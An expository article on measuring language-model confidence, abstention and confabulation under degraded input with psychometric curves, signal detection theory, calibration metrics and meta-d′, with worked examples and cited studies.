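# Psychometric curves for language models under degraded input: confidence, abstention and confabulation

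## What do a psychometric curve, sensitivity and criterion measure?

A psychometric curve is a graph of how often an observer gives a certain response as the evidence grows stronger or weaker. It belongs to psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on the physical stimulus. Gustav Fechner laid the foundations of the field in a book published in 1860. For most of the curve's history, the observers were people judging, for example, which of two weights was heavier or whether a faint tone had sounded. Researchers now draw the same kind of curve for language models, the programs behind chatbots. They weaken the evidence by cutting a passage short, corrupting its words, blurring an image or removing the input entirely. The degradation level is the measured amount of this damage.

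Suppose we give a model a four-sentence passage about a bridge and ask, "In what year did the bridge open?" The passage includes the year, and the model answers 1931. We delete a sentence about the engineer, and the answer stays the same. We then delete the sentence with the opening year, but the passage still shows that construction began in 1927 and took four years, and the model still answers 1931. When we leave only the start date, it answers 1929 in the same flat tone. When we remove the whole passage, it replies that it lacks the information.

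Each reply is correct, wrong or an abstention, and this one question has produced all three. Another question might have gone differently at every step, so five replies are too few for a measurement. If several hundred questions are degraded in the same way, the shares of correct replies, wrong replies and abstentions form three curves that add up to 1 at each degradation level.

### The curve and its parameters

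Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give the usual formula. With x for evidence strength, the probability of a correct answer is

P(x) = guess + (1 − guess − lapse) × F(x)

where F is an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. The logistic, Weibull and cumulative normal functions all serve, and each has two adjustable numbers of its own, which between them set where the climb happens and how fast it goes.

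A psychometric curve plots the share of correct answers against evidence strength, and it rises in an S shape. On the far left, where the input carries no information, the curve is flat at the guess rate. On the far right it flattens again slightly below 1, and the remaining gap is the lapse rate, the share of errors that happen even on clean input. The curve midpoint is the evidence strength at which the curve has risen halfway from floor to ceiling, and the slope is its steepness there. With four answer options and a lapse rate of 0.03, for instance, the floor is 0.25, the ceiling is 0.97 and the height at the midpoint is 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.61. When the horizontal axis shows degradation level instead, the curve falls from left to right.

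Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, call the guess rate (the curve's floor) and the lapse rate (which sets its ceiling) nuisance parameters, because neither describes the sensory mechanism. This makes sense for human subjects in a laboratory, since the number of options usually fixes the floor and lapses of attention lower the ceiling. The floor deserves more attention with a language model. The model's training data may include the bridge, so it may answer 1931 without the passage, which can put the floor well above chance. And if the model can abstain, a floor of zero correct answers doesn't distinguish a model that always declines from one that always invents a year.

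The midpoint is ambiguous too. Prins and Kingdom point out that in some tasks it measures how detectable the stimulus is, and in others only a bias toward one response. Suppose a curve plots how often a model attempts an answer against evidence strength, and the midpoint falls at high evidence strength. The model may be bad at telling intact passages from degraded ones, or it may tell them apart well but require strong evidence before it answers.

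### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates those two possibilities. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, its modern form emerged from statistics and psychophysics at nearly the same time in the early 1950s. David Green and John Swets set it out for psychologists in an influential 1966 book.

Signal detection theory applies to any task that involves telling two kinds of case apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lies and truths, diseased and healthy patients, and guilty and innocent defendants. For a language model deciding whether it can answer a question, the "signal" cases might be passages that contain the answer and the "noise" cases passages that have lost it. Each passage produces some amount of internal evidence that the question is answerable. This amount varies between passages,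 so the signal cases form a bell curve along the evidence scale, and the noise cases form a second, overlapping curve lower on the scale. The model responds yes when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. A yes to a signal case is a hit, and a yes to a noise case is a false alarm. The hit rate H is therefore the share of the signal curve above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of the noise curve above it.

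A lower cut-off raises both rates together. The only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at once is to reduce the overlap between the bells. Two formulas put numbers on this:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two bells in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between them. A positive c marks a conservative observer, who leans toward no. (Some authors omit the minus sign, Stanislaw and Todorov warn, and then the reading is the other way round.)

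Suppose a model gets 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable passages, and attempts an answer on 90 of the answerable ones and 10 of the unanswerable ones. Then H = 0.90 and FA = 0.10, the z values are 1.28 and −1.28, and so d′ = 2.56 and c = 0. Now suppose that telling the model to be careful moves the cut-off up by one standard deviation and leaves the bell curves unchanged. The model then attempts 61 of the answerable passages and 1 of the unanswerable ones. Its c rises to 1 and its d′ is still 2.56, but its share of right decisions drops from 90% to 80%. Someone who looked only at that share could wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at telling the passages apart.

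Real models can differ in this way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two small open models on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell when to call an outside tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

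The method needs both kinds of case. OECS gives the example of a memory test of 25 faces, all of which the person has already studied. Someone with no memory who responds "yes" every time scores 100%. A test of abstention that contains only unanswerable questions has the same flaw, since a model that refuses everything will pass it. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This can easily happen when there are few cases or the cases are very easy. One remedy that Stanislaw and Todorov describe is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind, before calculating the rates.

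Sensitivity and criterion also appear in the psychometric curve. Suppose the internal evidence is normally distributed with a mean of kx and a standard deviation of 1, where x is the evidence strength, and the observer responds yes when the internal evidence exceeds a cut-off t. The probability of a yes is then Φ(kx − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal function, one of the S-shapes above. The slope depends on k, which is the increase in d′ per unit of evidence strength. The curve crosses one half at x = t/k, so its midpoint depends on both the cut-off and the sensitivity.

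Dong and colleagues asked models whether a tool was a wise choice in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They scored the evidence for yes from −3 to +3 by a fixed rule and fitted a logistic curve to each model's rate of yes answers. The curves' midpoints had a correlation of 0.999 with the ratio c/d′. A shift in the midpoint as the input degrades therefore does not by itself prove that the criterion has moved.

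The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves from very strict to very lenient. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the observer never responds yes, to the top right, where the observer always does. The curve is a straight diagonal for an observer who cannot tell the cases apart and bows toward the top left for a better one. Changing the criterion moves the observer along the same curve, while changing the sensitivity moves the observer to a different curve. The area under the curve is normally between 0.5 (no discrimination) and 1 (perfect). It equals the share of pairs, each containing one signal case and one non-signal case, in which the observer would pick out the signal. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, the area is Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.965 for the model with d′ = 2.56.

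d′ assumes that the two evidence distributions are equally wide. This can't be tested with yes/no data, but it can with graded ratings, because each step of the rating scale acts as a cut-off and adds a point to the ROC curve. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the assumption on three open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the probability each model gave to its own answers to factual questions as the rating. In all 42 conditions, the evidence for correct answers was more spread out than the evidence for wrong ones. When the spreads differ, d′ changes with the criterion, so the area under the ROC curve is the safer measure.

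### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

where ℓᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. With three candidate tokens whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the top one gets a probability of 67% at T = 1, 87% at T = 0.5 and 51% at T = 2. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is sampling, and it is why the same question can bring different answers on different tries.

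Changing a model's temperature resembles shifting a criterion in that it sharpens or flattens the response probabilities without changing the logits. But Cacioli points out that a person who becomes more lenient still faces the same stimulus, while a model at a higher temperature may write a different answer, and its confidence then concerns that answer instead.

Answer-logit confidence is a score computed from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its answer. The simplest version multiplies them together. Longer answers get lower products merely because they have more tokens, so researchers often correct for length. For example, token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 multiply to 0.65, and the cube root of that is 0.87. Stated confidence is instead a figure the model includes in its reply when prompted, such as "80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration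 as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that the two are not interchangeable and that a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on the other.

### Calibration is not discrimination

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. A model that loses accuracy as its passage shrinks can stay calibrated if its confidence falls to match.

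Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by the number of answers nₘ in it:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The result depends on where the bin edges fall, a choice that papers rarely justify, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain. The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

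Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC is again the area under the ROC curve, with the model's correct answers as the signal cases and its wrong answers as the noise cases. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that a tie counts as one half.

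Two imaginary forecasters, each right on 70 questions out of 100, show how far these measures can part company:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 on every correct answer, 0.85 on every wrong one | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The forecaster who always answers "0.70" is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint of which 30 answers are wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) also warns about this problem. The other forecaster is badly overconfident, yet discarding every answer below 0.90 would remove all the mistakes and no correct answers. The two have similar Brier scores because the score combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling would fix the overconfident forecaster's calibration without changing its AUROC, which depends only on the order of its confidence values. It can't help the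 constant forecaster separate right answers from wrong ones, because they would all still have the same confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rate AUROC as less useful for deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. That seems too harsh when the input is degraded, since the practical problem is then often deciding which answers to withhold. A model that gives every answer the same confidence can be well calibrated, but its scores don't help with that decision.

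### Abstention and confabulation

A model abstains when it declines to answer or replies that the information is insufficient. Machine learning researchers study abstention as selective prediction, where a system skips low-confidence questions to be more accurate on the rest. A model's answering threshold is the lowest confidence at which it answers instead of abstaining.

The best threshold depends on how answers are scored. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points, then answering at confidence p earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This beats abstaining when p is above k/(1 + k), so a penalty of 3 points puts the threshold at 0.75. Most benchmarks set the penalty at zero. Following Kalai and colleagues (2025), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that this scoring gives a blind guess a higher expected score than "I don't know" and rewards models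 for confident guessing.

For degraded input, confabulation can be defined as stating a specific wrong answer as fact when the input does not support it. The reply "1929" about the bridge was a confabulation. The year 1931, recalled from training data without seeing the passage, would not count because it is correct. Clinicians use the word for statements by patients with brain damage that do not fit the patients' history or present situation. The closest clinical equivalent is provoked confabulation, in which a patient responds to a question by making up an answer instead of admitting ignorance. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) bases a method for collecting data on it.

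Papers on language models define confabulation differently. "Hallucination" is the broad word for output with no grounding in reality, and *ReFACT* (2025) notes that authors use it and related terms inconsistently. *ReFACT* defines confabulation as fluent, plausible text with subtle factual errors. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word for answers that are both incorrect and arbitrary, and detects them by measuring uncertainty over the meanings of a model's possible answers. This method would flag a model that answers the same question with 1929, then 1934, then 1930, but not one that answers 1929 every time, even if 1929 is wrong. Farquhar concedes in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that the method misses consistent mistakes.

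*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses nearly the reverse definition. It calls a wrong answer a confabulation if no change at inference time (when the trained model is in use) corrects it, for example because the training data lacked the fact. It contrasts this with a semantic illusion, an error that occurs although the relevant knowledge is present, as when people who know the story of Noah answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Read literally, this definition of confabulation would exclude most errors caused by degraded input, because restoring the missing sentence is a change at inference time and will often correct the answer.

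## Which decision is being measured: the answer, the confidence or the refusal to answer?

Suppose a researcher removes the word "the" from half of a set of sentences and asks a model whether each sentence is missing a word. The model answers yes or no and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. It may also decline to answer. The researcher can analyse three decisions, each with its own d′ and c.

| Decision | Signal case | Noise case | Response that counts as yes | What d′ measures | What a high c means |
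|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Task answer | A sentence with a missing word | An intact sentence | "A word is missing" | How well the model tells damaged sentences from intact ones | The model seldom reports a missing word |
| (b) Confidence | An answer the model got right | An answer the model got wrong | High confidence | How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | The model is seldom confident |
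| (c) Answering or abstaining | A question with enough information | A question without it | Giving an answer | How well the model tells answerable questions from unanswerable ones | The model often abstains |

For (a) and (c), the researcher decides before the experiment which cases are signals. For example, in QuestBench, one of the benchmarks Dong and colleagues used, each of 939 fully specified reasoning tasks has a twin with one variable removed, and the model is asked whether it has enough information for a single correct answer. For (b), the grouping depends on whether the model answers each case correctly. Two models that see the same sentences make different mistakes, so their confidence is tested on different groupings. Degrading the input also turns right answers into wrong ones, so cases change groups as the degradation level rises.

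### Caution in one study, recklessness in another

The sign of c depends on which response the researcher counts as yes, so similar values can describe opposite biases. Dong and colleagues count acting as yes. On 600 examples from When2Call, Gemma-2-9b had a c of +0.78 and was too cautious, rarely calling the tool. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count abstaining as yes, so their c of 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash describes a model that often acts when it should hold back.

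The same problem arises in safety research, where a high c can mean less caution. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), the signal is an unsafe request and the response is an explicit refusal, so a model with a high c complies with more unsafe requests. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses mapping (a). A model that reads images rates damaged buildings Green, Yellow or Red, and Red is the signal. The paper calls a high c "conservative", which is the standard term, but a model with a high c gives fewer Red ratings, so people may occupy more of the damaged buildings.

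Converting between the two codings is easy if the researcher swaps both the signal and the response. The new hit rate is then 1 − FA and the new false-alarm rate is 1 − H. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p),

new d′ = −z(FA) + z(H) = d′

new c = −½ [−z(FA) − z(H)] = −c

If acting is counted as the "yes" response, Gemini's criterion (c) changes from 0.85 to −0.85, while sensitivity stays the same. Readers therefore need to know which response counted as a "yes" to interpret a published c.

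### Type 1 and type 2 judgments

Psychologists call a judgment about the stimulus type 1 and a judgment about one's own answer type 2. These terms are unrelated to Type I and Type II errors in statistics. Mapping (a) is type 1 and mapping (b) is type 2. Abstention is type 1 if the researcher scores it against whether the question was answerable from the input, and type 2 if the researcher scores it against whether the model's answer would have been right. If a model answers correctly without the passage because the bridge's opening year was in its training data, its decision to answer is wrong by the type 1 standard but right by the type 2 standard.

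AUROC is a type 2 measure, and some papers write it as AUC2 or AUROC2. Its weakness is that it falls when the task gets harder, even if the observer makes perfect use of the evidence.

To see why, imagine an ideal observer whose answer depends on which side of the cut-off the evidence falls, and whose confidence is the distance from the cut-off. When d′ is 3, the few wrong answers mostly come from evidence that has only just crossed to the wrong side, so they get low confidence. When d′ is 1, the evidence behind wrong answers lies further from the cut-off relative to the evidence behind right ones, and confidence separates the two groups less well. If the observer has no bias and a continuous confidence scale, the arithmetic gives these values:

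| d′ | Share of answers correct | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |

Degrading the input moves a model down this table. The ideal observer's AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.66 along the way, so the same drop in a language model does not by itself show that corruption impairs its self-monitoring. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, object to almost all earlier work on language models' confidence for this reason. They argue that the type 1 d′ normally sets an upper limit on how informative confidence can be, so one cannot call confidence good or bad without knowing d′.

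### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the researcher collected. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced it for human subjects in 2012.

The derivation starts from the two bell curves of signal detection theory, with a standard deviation of 1 and means at +D/2 for signal cases and −D/2 for noise cases. The ideal observer says yes when the evidence exceeds the cut-off c, and says yes with high confidence when it also exceeds a stricter cut-off t. Among the correct yes answers, the share with high confidence is

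h = Φ(D/2 − t) / Φ(D/2 − c)

and among the wrong yes answers it is

f = Φ(−D/2 − t) / Φ(−D/2 − c)

The researcher already knows h and f from the data, and searches for the D and t that reproduce them. The "no" answers get the same treatment on the other side of c, and a longer rating scale adds one more cut-off per step. A program then finds the values that make all the ratings most likely, with the restriction that c/D must equal the observer's real c/d′. The resulting D is meta-d′. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the metacognitive efficiency:

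M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A model with d′ = 2 and c = 0 might report high confidence on 72% of its right answers and 51% of its wrong ones. These rates satisfy the equations when D = 1 and t = 0.5, so meta-d′ is 1 and the M-ratio is 0.5. An ideal observer with the same d′ and the same rate of high confidence on right answers would report high confidence on only 27% of its wrong ones, so the model had enough evidence to report low confidence on many more of its errors.

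An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers. A value above 1 means that confidence also draws on information beyond what drove the answer, as Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Some researchers prefer the difference, meta-d′ − d′, to the ratio.

Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026) include a useful check in *metasignal*, a software package for these measures. They simulate an ideal observer that answers from the sign of the evidence and sets its confidence, on a four-point scale, by the evidence's distance from zero. After 800 trials, the program estimates a d′ of 1.93, a meta-d′ of 1.84 and an M-ratio of 0.955, close to the true value of 1. The AUROC is only 0.76, which would look mediocre to a reader unaware of the task's difficulty.

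### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean, who also tested whether a stated risk shifts a model's criterion, measured the M-ratio of three 2025 models: GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without its thinking mode, and Mistral-Medium-2508. The first task was to judge whether a sentence or fragment was positive or negative, and the second was to judge whether a sentence came from speech or writing. The third was the missing-word task, in which each sentence had "the" deleted with a probability of one half. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the other two, one sentence per conversation, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply.

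| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Spoken or written | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
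| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1, so no model's confidence ratings used all the evidence available for its answers. The models differed most on the missing word, where GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, although all three had similar d′ on positive and negative sentences.

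The M-ratio helps distinguish worse self-monitoring from a harder task. DeepSeek's AUROC was 0.80 on the first task and 0.57 on the missing word, but its M-ratios of 0.69 and 0.71 were not significantly different. Its confidence used about the same share of the evidence in both tasks, but the second task provided much less evidence. Mistral's M-ratio fell significantly, from 0.90 to 0.69, so its confidence got worse by more than the difficulty explains. Across the nine combinations, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9.

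Difficulty is probably not the only reason for DeepSeek's low AUROC. DeepSeek's meta-d′ on that task was 0.89, and an unbiased ideal observer with a d′ of 0.89 would reach an AUROC of about 0.64 if it rated its confidence on a continuous scale. The models used the full five-point scale only in the first task, and ratings concentrated on a few values produce ties, which pull AUROC toward 0.5.

AUROC and the M-ratio can rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on spoken and written ones (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to illustrate the point, and nobody would normally compare different models on different tasks. Within a single task, the two measures mostly agreed about which model was better. However, AUROC is most misleading when comparing the same model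 at several levels of difficulty, as a degradation study does.

### Open-ended questions

Most questions put to a language model are not yes-or-no questions. "In what year did the bridge open?" has no signal or noise case, so it has no type 1 d′. Can one still calculate an M-ratio?

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reported M-ratios, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, but later withdrew the result. In its 224,000 trials, four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, and confidence was calculated from the answer logits and corrected for length. Earlier versions of the paper treated right and wrong answers as the two kinds of case and confidence as the rating. The July 2026 version explains that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio has to be near 1. The remaining variation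 reflects unequal spreads in the bell curves for right and wrong answers. The M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a measure of those spreads.

The new version replaces the M-ratio with a measure from information theory that Peter Dayan proposed in 2023:

normalised metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. If a model is right half the time, H is 1 bit. If 80% of the answers in its more confident half are right and 20% in the other half, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits and the score is 0.28. The measure doesn't assume normal distributions or require a type 1 decision.

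These are the results for the 5,000 questions from the trivia set, at a temperature of 1. The slope is the spread of the evidence for wrong answers divided by the spread for right ones:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Normalised information | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.478 | 0.847 | 0.300 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.584 | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.560 | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.78 |
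| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.627 | 0.760 | 0.151 | 1.01 |

Gemma has the second-highest slope, so an M-ratio that follows the slope would tend to rank it near the top, while AUROC ranks it last. This disagreement is an artefact, unlike the one in the three-task experiment. The normalised information ranks the models in the same order as AUROC, both on these questions and on a second set of 3,000.

When each model answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident, Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy rises from 47.8% to 74.0%, a gain of 26 points, and Gemma's rises from 62.7% to 80.1%, a gain of 17. Gemma is still the more accurate model, but it gains the least from selecting questions by confidence.

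Cacioli also had to correct the grading. The automatic scorer often rejected right answers inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative. An earlier finding, that the more accurate models had less informative confidence, no longer held. People judged 18% of the answers that the new scorer still rejects to be correct. Such mistakes affect any type 2 measure, because the grades determine which cases count as signals. Degraded input could make this worse if it changes how long or how hedged a model's answers are.

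### Objections to the M-ratio

The M-ratio should not depend on how hard the task is or on how confident the observer tends to be. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that recent work on human subjects has challenged both claims, but they still recommend the M-ratio wherever it applies. They cite a 2025 comparison by Dobromir Rahnev, who tested 17 measures of metacognition and judged the M-ratio a good default. Ranjan and colleagues, who reimplemented all 17, say that none is best for every design.

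A second objection is that meta-d′ in its standard form assumes, as d′ does, that the underlying distributions are normal and equally wide. If the spreads were equal, the slopes in the table above would all be 1, but they run from 0.78 to 1.18. Llama-3-8B-Base has the wider spread among its wrong answers, the reverse of what Cacioli's earlier paper on signal detection reported for every condition. These slopes describe right and wrong answers to open questions, so they don't show that the assumption fails in a yes/no task, but they make it unwise to take the assumption for granted. Some versions of the meta-d′ model allow unequal spreads.

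The model-free measures also have problems. Normalised information doesn't assume bell curves, but it still depends on difficulty. For the unbiased ideal observer described earlier, it falls from about 0.32 at d′ = 3 to about 0.06 at d′ = 1. A researcher who plotted it against degradation level would see the same misleading decline as with AUROC. Rahnev proposed dividing the observed AUROC by the AUROC expected from the observer's d′ and criterion. This ratio allows for difficulty, but as d′ approaches zero, both values approach 0.5 and the ratio approaches 1, however poor the confidence ratings were at easier levels.

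In a degradation study, the M-ratio is the better choice if the task offers two alternatives. Researchers can often rewrite open questions as two-way choices, such as "Did the bridge open in 1931?", with a false year in half the cases. Liu and colleagues describe a method that converts multiple-choice items into two-way choices for this purpose.

The M-ratio still becomes unreliable at the most degraded end of the curve, because its denominator, d′, approaches zero there. If d′ is 0.1, an error of 0.1 in meta-d′ changes the ratio by 1. Errors of that size are realistic, since Ranjan and colleagues found that two programs fitting the same human data could differ by up to about 0.14 for individual participants. Even with 10,000 sentences and a d′ of 1.24, the 95% interval for Mistral's M-ratio on the missing word ran from 0.58 to 0.81. When the model is close to guessing, reporting d′ and meta-d′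 separately, with their intervals, is safer than reporting their ratio.

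## How is input degraded in measured steps and a curve fitted to the answers?

The number of sentences removed from a passage is a poor horizontal axis for a psychometric curve, because deletions that each count as one step can have very different effects. In the bridge example, deleting the sentence about the engineer removed nothing needed to work out the opening year, but deleting the length of construction made that impossible.

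### Nominal level and lost information

Each common way of degrading an input comes with its own scale:

| Method | Scale | What a step does |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Share of the text kept | Removes everything past a cut, relevant or not |
| Removing chosen facts | Number of needed facts missing | Removes evidence directly, once someone has identified it |
| Character noise | Share of characters deleted or replaced | Damages every word a little |
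| Blur | Width of the blur in pixels | Removes fine detail first and large shapes last |
| Pixel noise | Standard deviation of random changes in brightness | Hides faint detail under speckle |
| Background noise in sound | Signal-to-noise ratio in decibels | At 0 dB speech and noise have equal power; at −10 dB the noise has ten times as much |

Only the scale for chosen facts measures the amount of evidence. The others record the nominal level, meaning what the researcher did to the input, and inputs degraded to the same nominal level can lose very different amounts of information.

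If a program corrupts each character of the bridge passage with probability 0.08, all four digits of the opening year survive 0.92⁴ = 72% of the time. At probability 0.35, they survive only 0.65⁴ = 18% of the time, although about 65% of all characters are still intact. A reader can use context to repair "brdge" but not to recover a missing digit.

In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to 45 benchmark prompts at three settings of a typo parameter. Human raters then judged whether each prompt kept both its meaning and the information needed for the task. They judged that 88.3% did at a setting of 0.1, 76.7% at 0.4 and 63.3% at 0.7. The share of spoiled prompts therefore rose about threefold while the parameter rose sevenfold. Some of the accuracy that models lose at the top setting is due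 to these spoiled prompts rather than to models misreading intact ones.

The nominal level is still good enough for comparing models on identical inputs. On grade-school maths problems, the heaviest typos cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 96.8% to 91.0% and Llama-3-8B's from 76.9% to 58.1%.

Image crops of the same size can also affect a model's answers differently, depending on what they keep. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) used pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder instead of a parrot. They cropped each picture either to the surprising object or to a random region of the same size. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave the answer that the picture supported 83% to 91% of the time with the object crop, but 30% to 51% with the random crop.

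### Signed axes

A signed axis runs from inputs that favour one answer to inputs that favour the other, whereas blur and truncation only remove information. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed models two patches of visual noise and asked which had the higher contrast. The axis was the right patch's contrast minus the left patch's, and it ranged from about −0.40 to +0.40. At zero, the patches have equal contrast and neither answer is correct.

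On such an axis, researchers plot how often the model answers "right" rather than how often it is correct. The curve should climb from near 0 to near 1, and an unbiased model's curve crosses one half at zero. If the curve crosses elsewhere, the model is biased toward one response. For example, when Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to say which of two circles was larger, its fitted curve implied that it would answer "below" only about one time in eight for circles of equal size.

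A text can have a signed axis too. A passage might quote three sources that date the bridge to 1931 and one that dates it to 1934, and the researcher could vary how many sources support each date.

Kumaran and colleagues also blurred pictures of simple 3D scenes and asked, for example, whether two groups of objects were equal in number. Blur favours neither yes nor no, so the curve can only show accuracy falling toward its floor. A bias toward yes raises accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and lowers it on the rest, so a curve that pools both kinds hides the bias. The researchers add that nobody knows how blur translates into a model's internal evidence, and that the relation may not even be monotonic.

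### What a model can answer with no input

A model can sometimes answer correctly without the evidence by recalling its training data or using hints in the question. This can raise the floor of the curve above 1 divided by the number of options, so researchers have to measure the floor by asking every question with the evidence withheld. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models without the picture still averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which requires expert knowledge. The floor was much lower in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), where six open models answered only 5% to 9% of the basic questions correctly without the image, compared with 40% to 69% with it.

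The floor also limits how far accuracy can fall as the input is degraded. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy with and without images in ten domains, from chest X-rays to video frames. Images raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the domain. In the domain with the smallest gain, an accuracy curve would be nearly flat however well the model read the images.

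For text, *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) defines context gain as the score with the passage minus the score without it. However, the temperature and the instructions also differ between the two conditions. The model is told to rely only on the passage when it has one, and to use prior knowledge and its best judgment when it doesn't. A model told to use its best judgment will probably guess more and abstain less, so some of the gain may come from the wording. In a degradation study, the no-input condition should use the same prompt as every other level.

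A researcher can withhold an image by attaching no image, a black one or the wrong one, and the choice affects which failures the test finds. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image did not support the question. The trained models stopped treating black images as evidence. Most of their remaining failures, which a test with only black images would have missed, came from wrong images of the expected type, such as another patient's X-ray.

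### Keeping the length constant

Deleting sentences also shortens the prompt, and length might affect accuracy by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that padding prompts with 30,000 spaces lowered performance by up to 17% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and up to 20% for Llama-3-8B.

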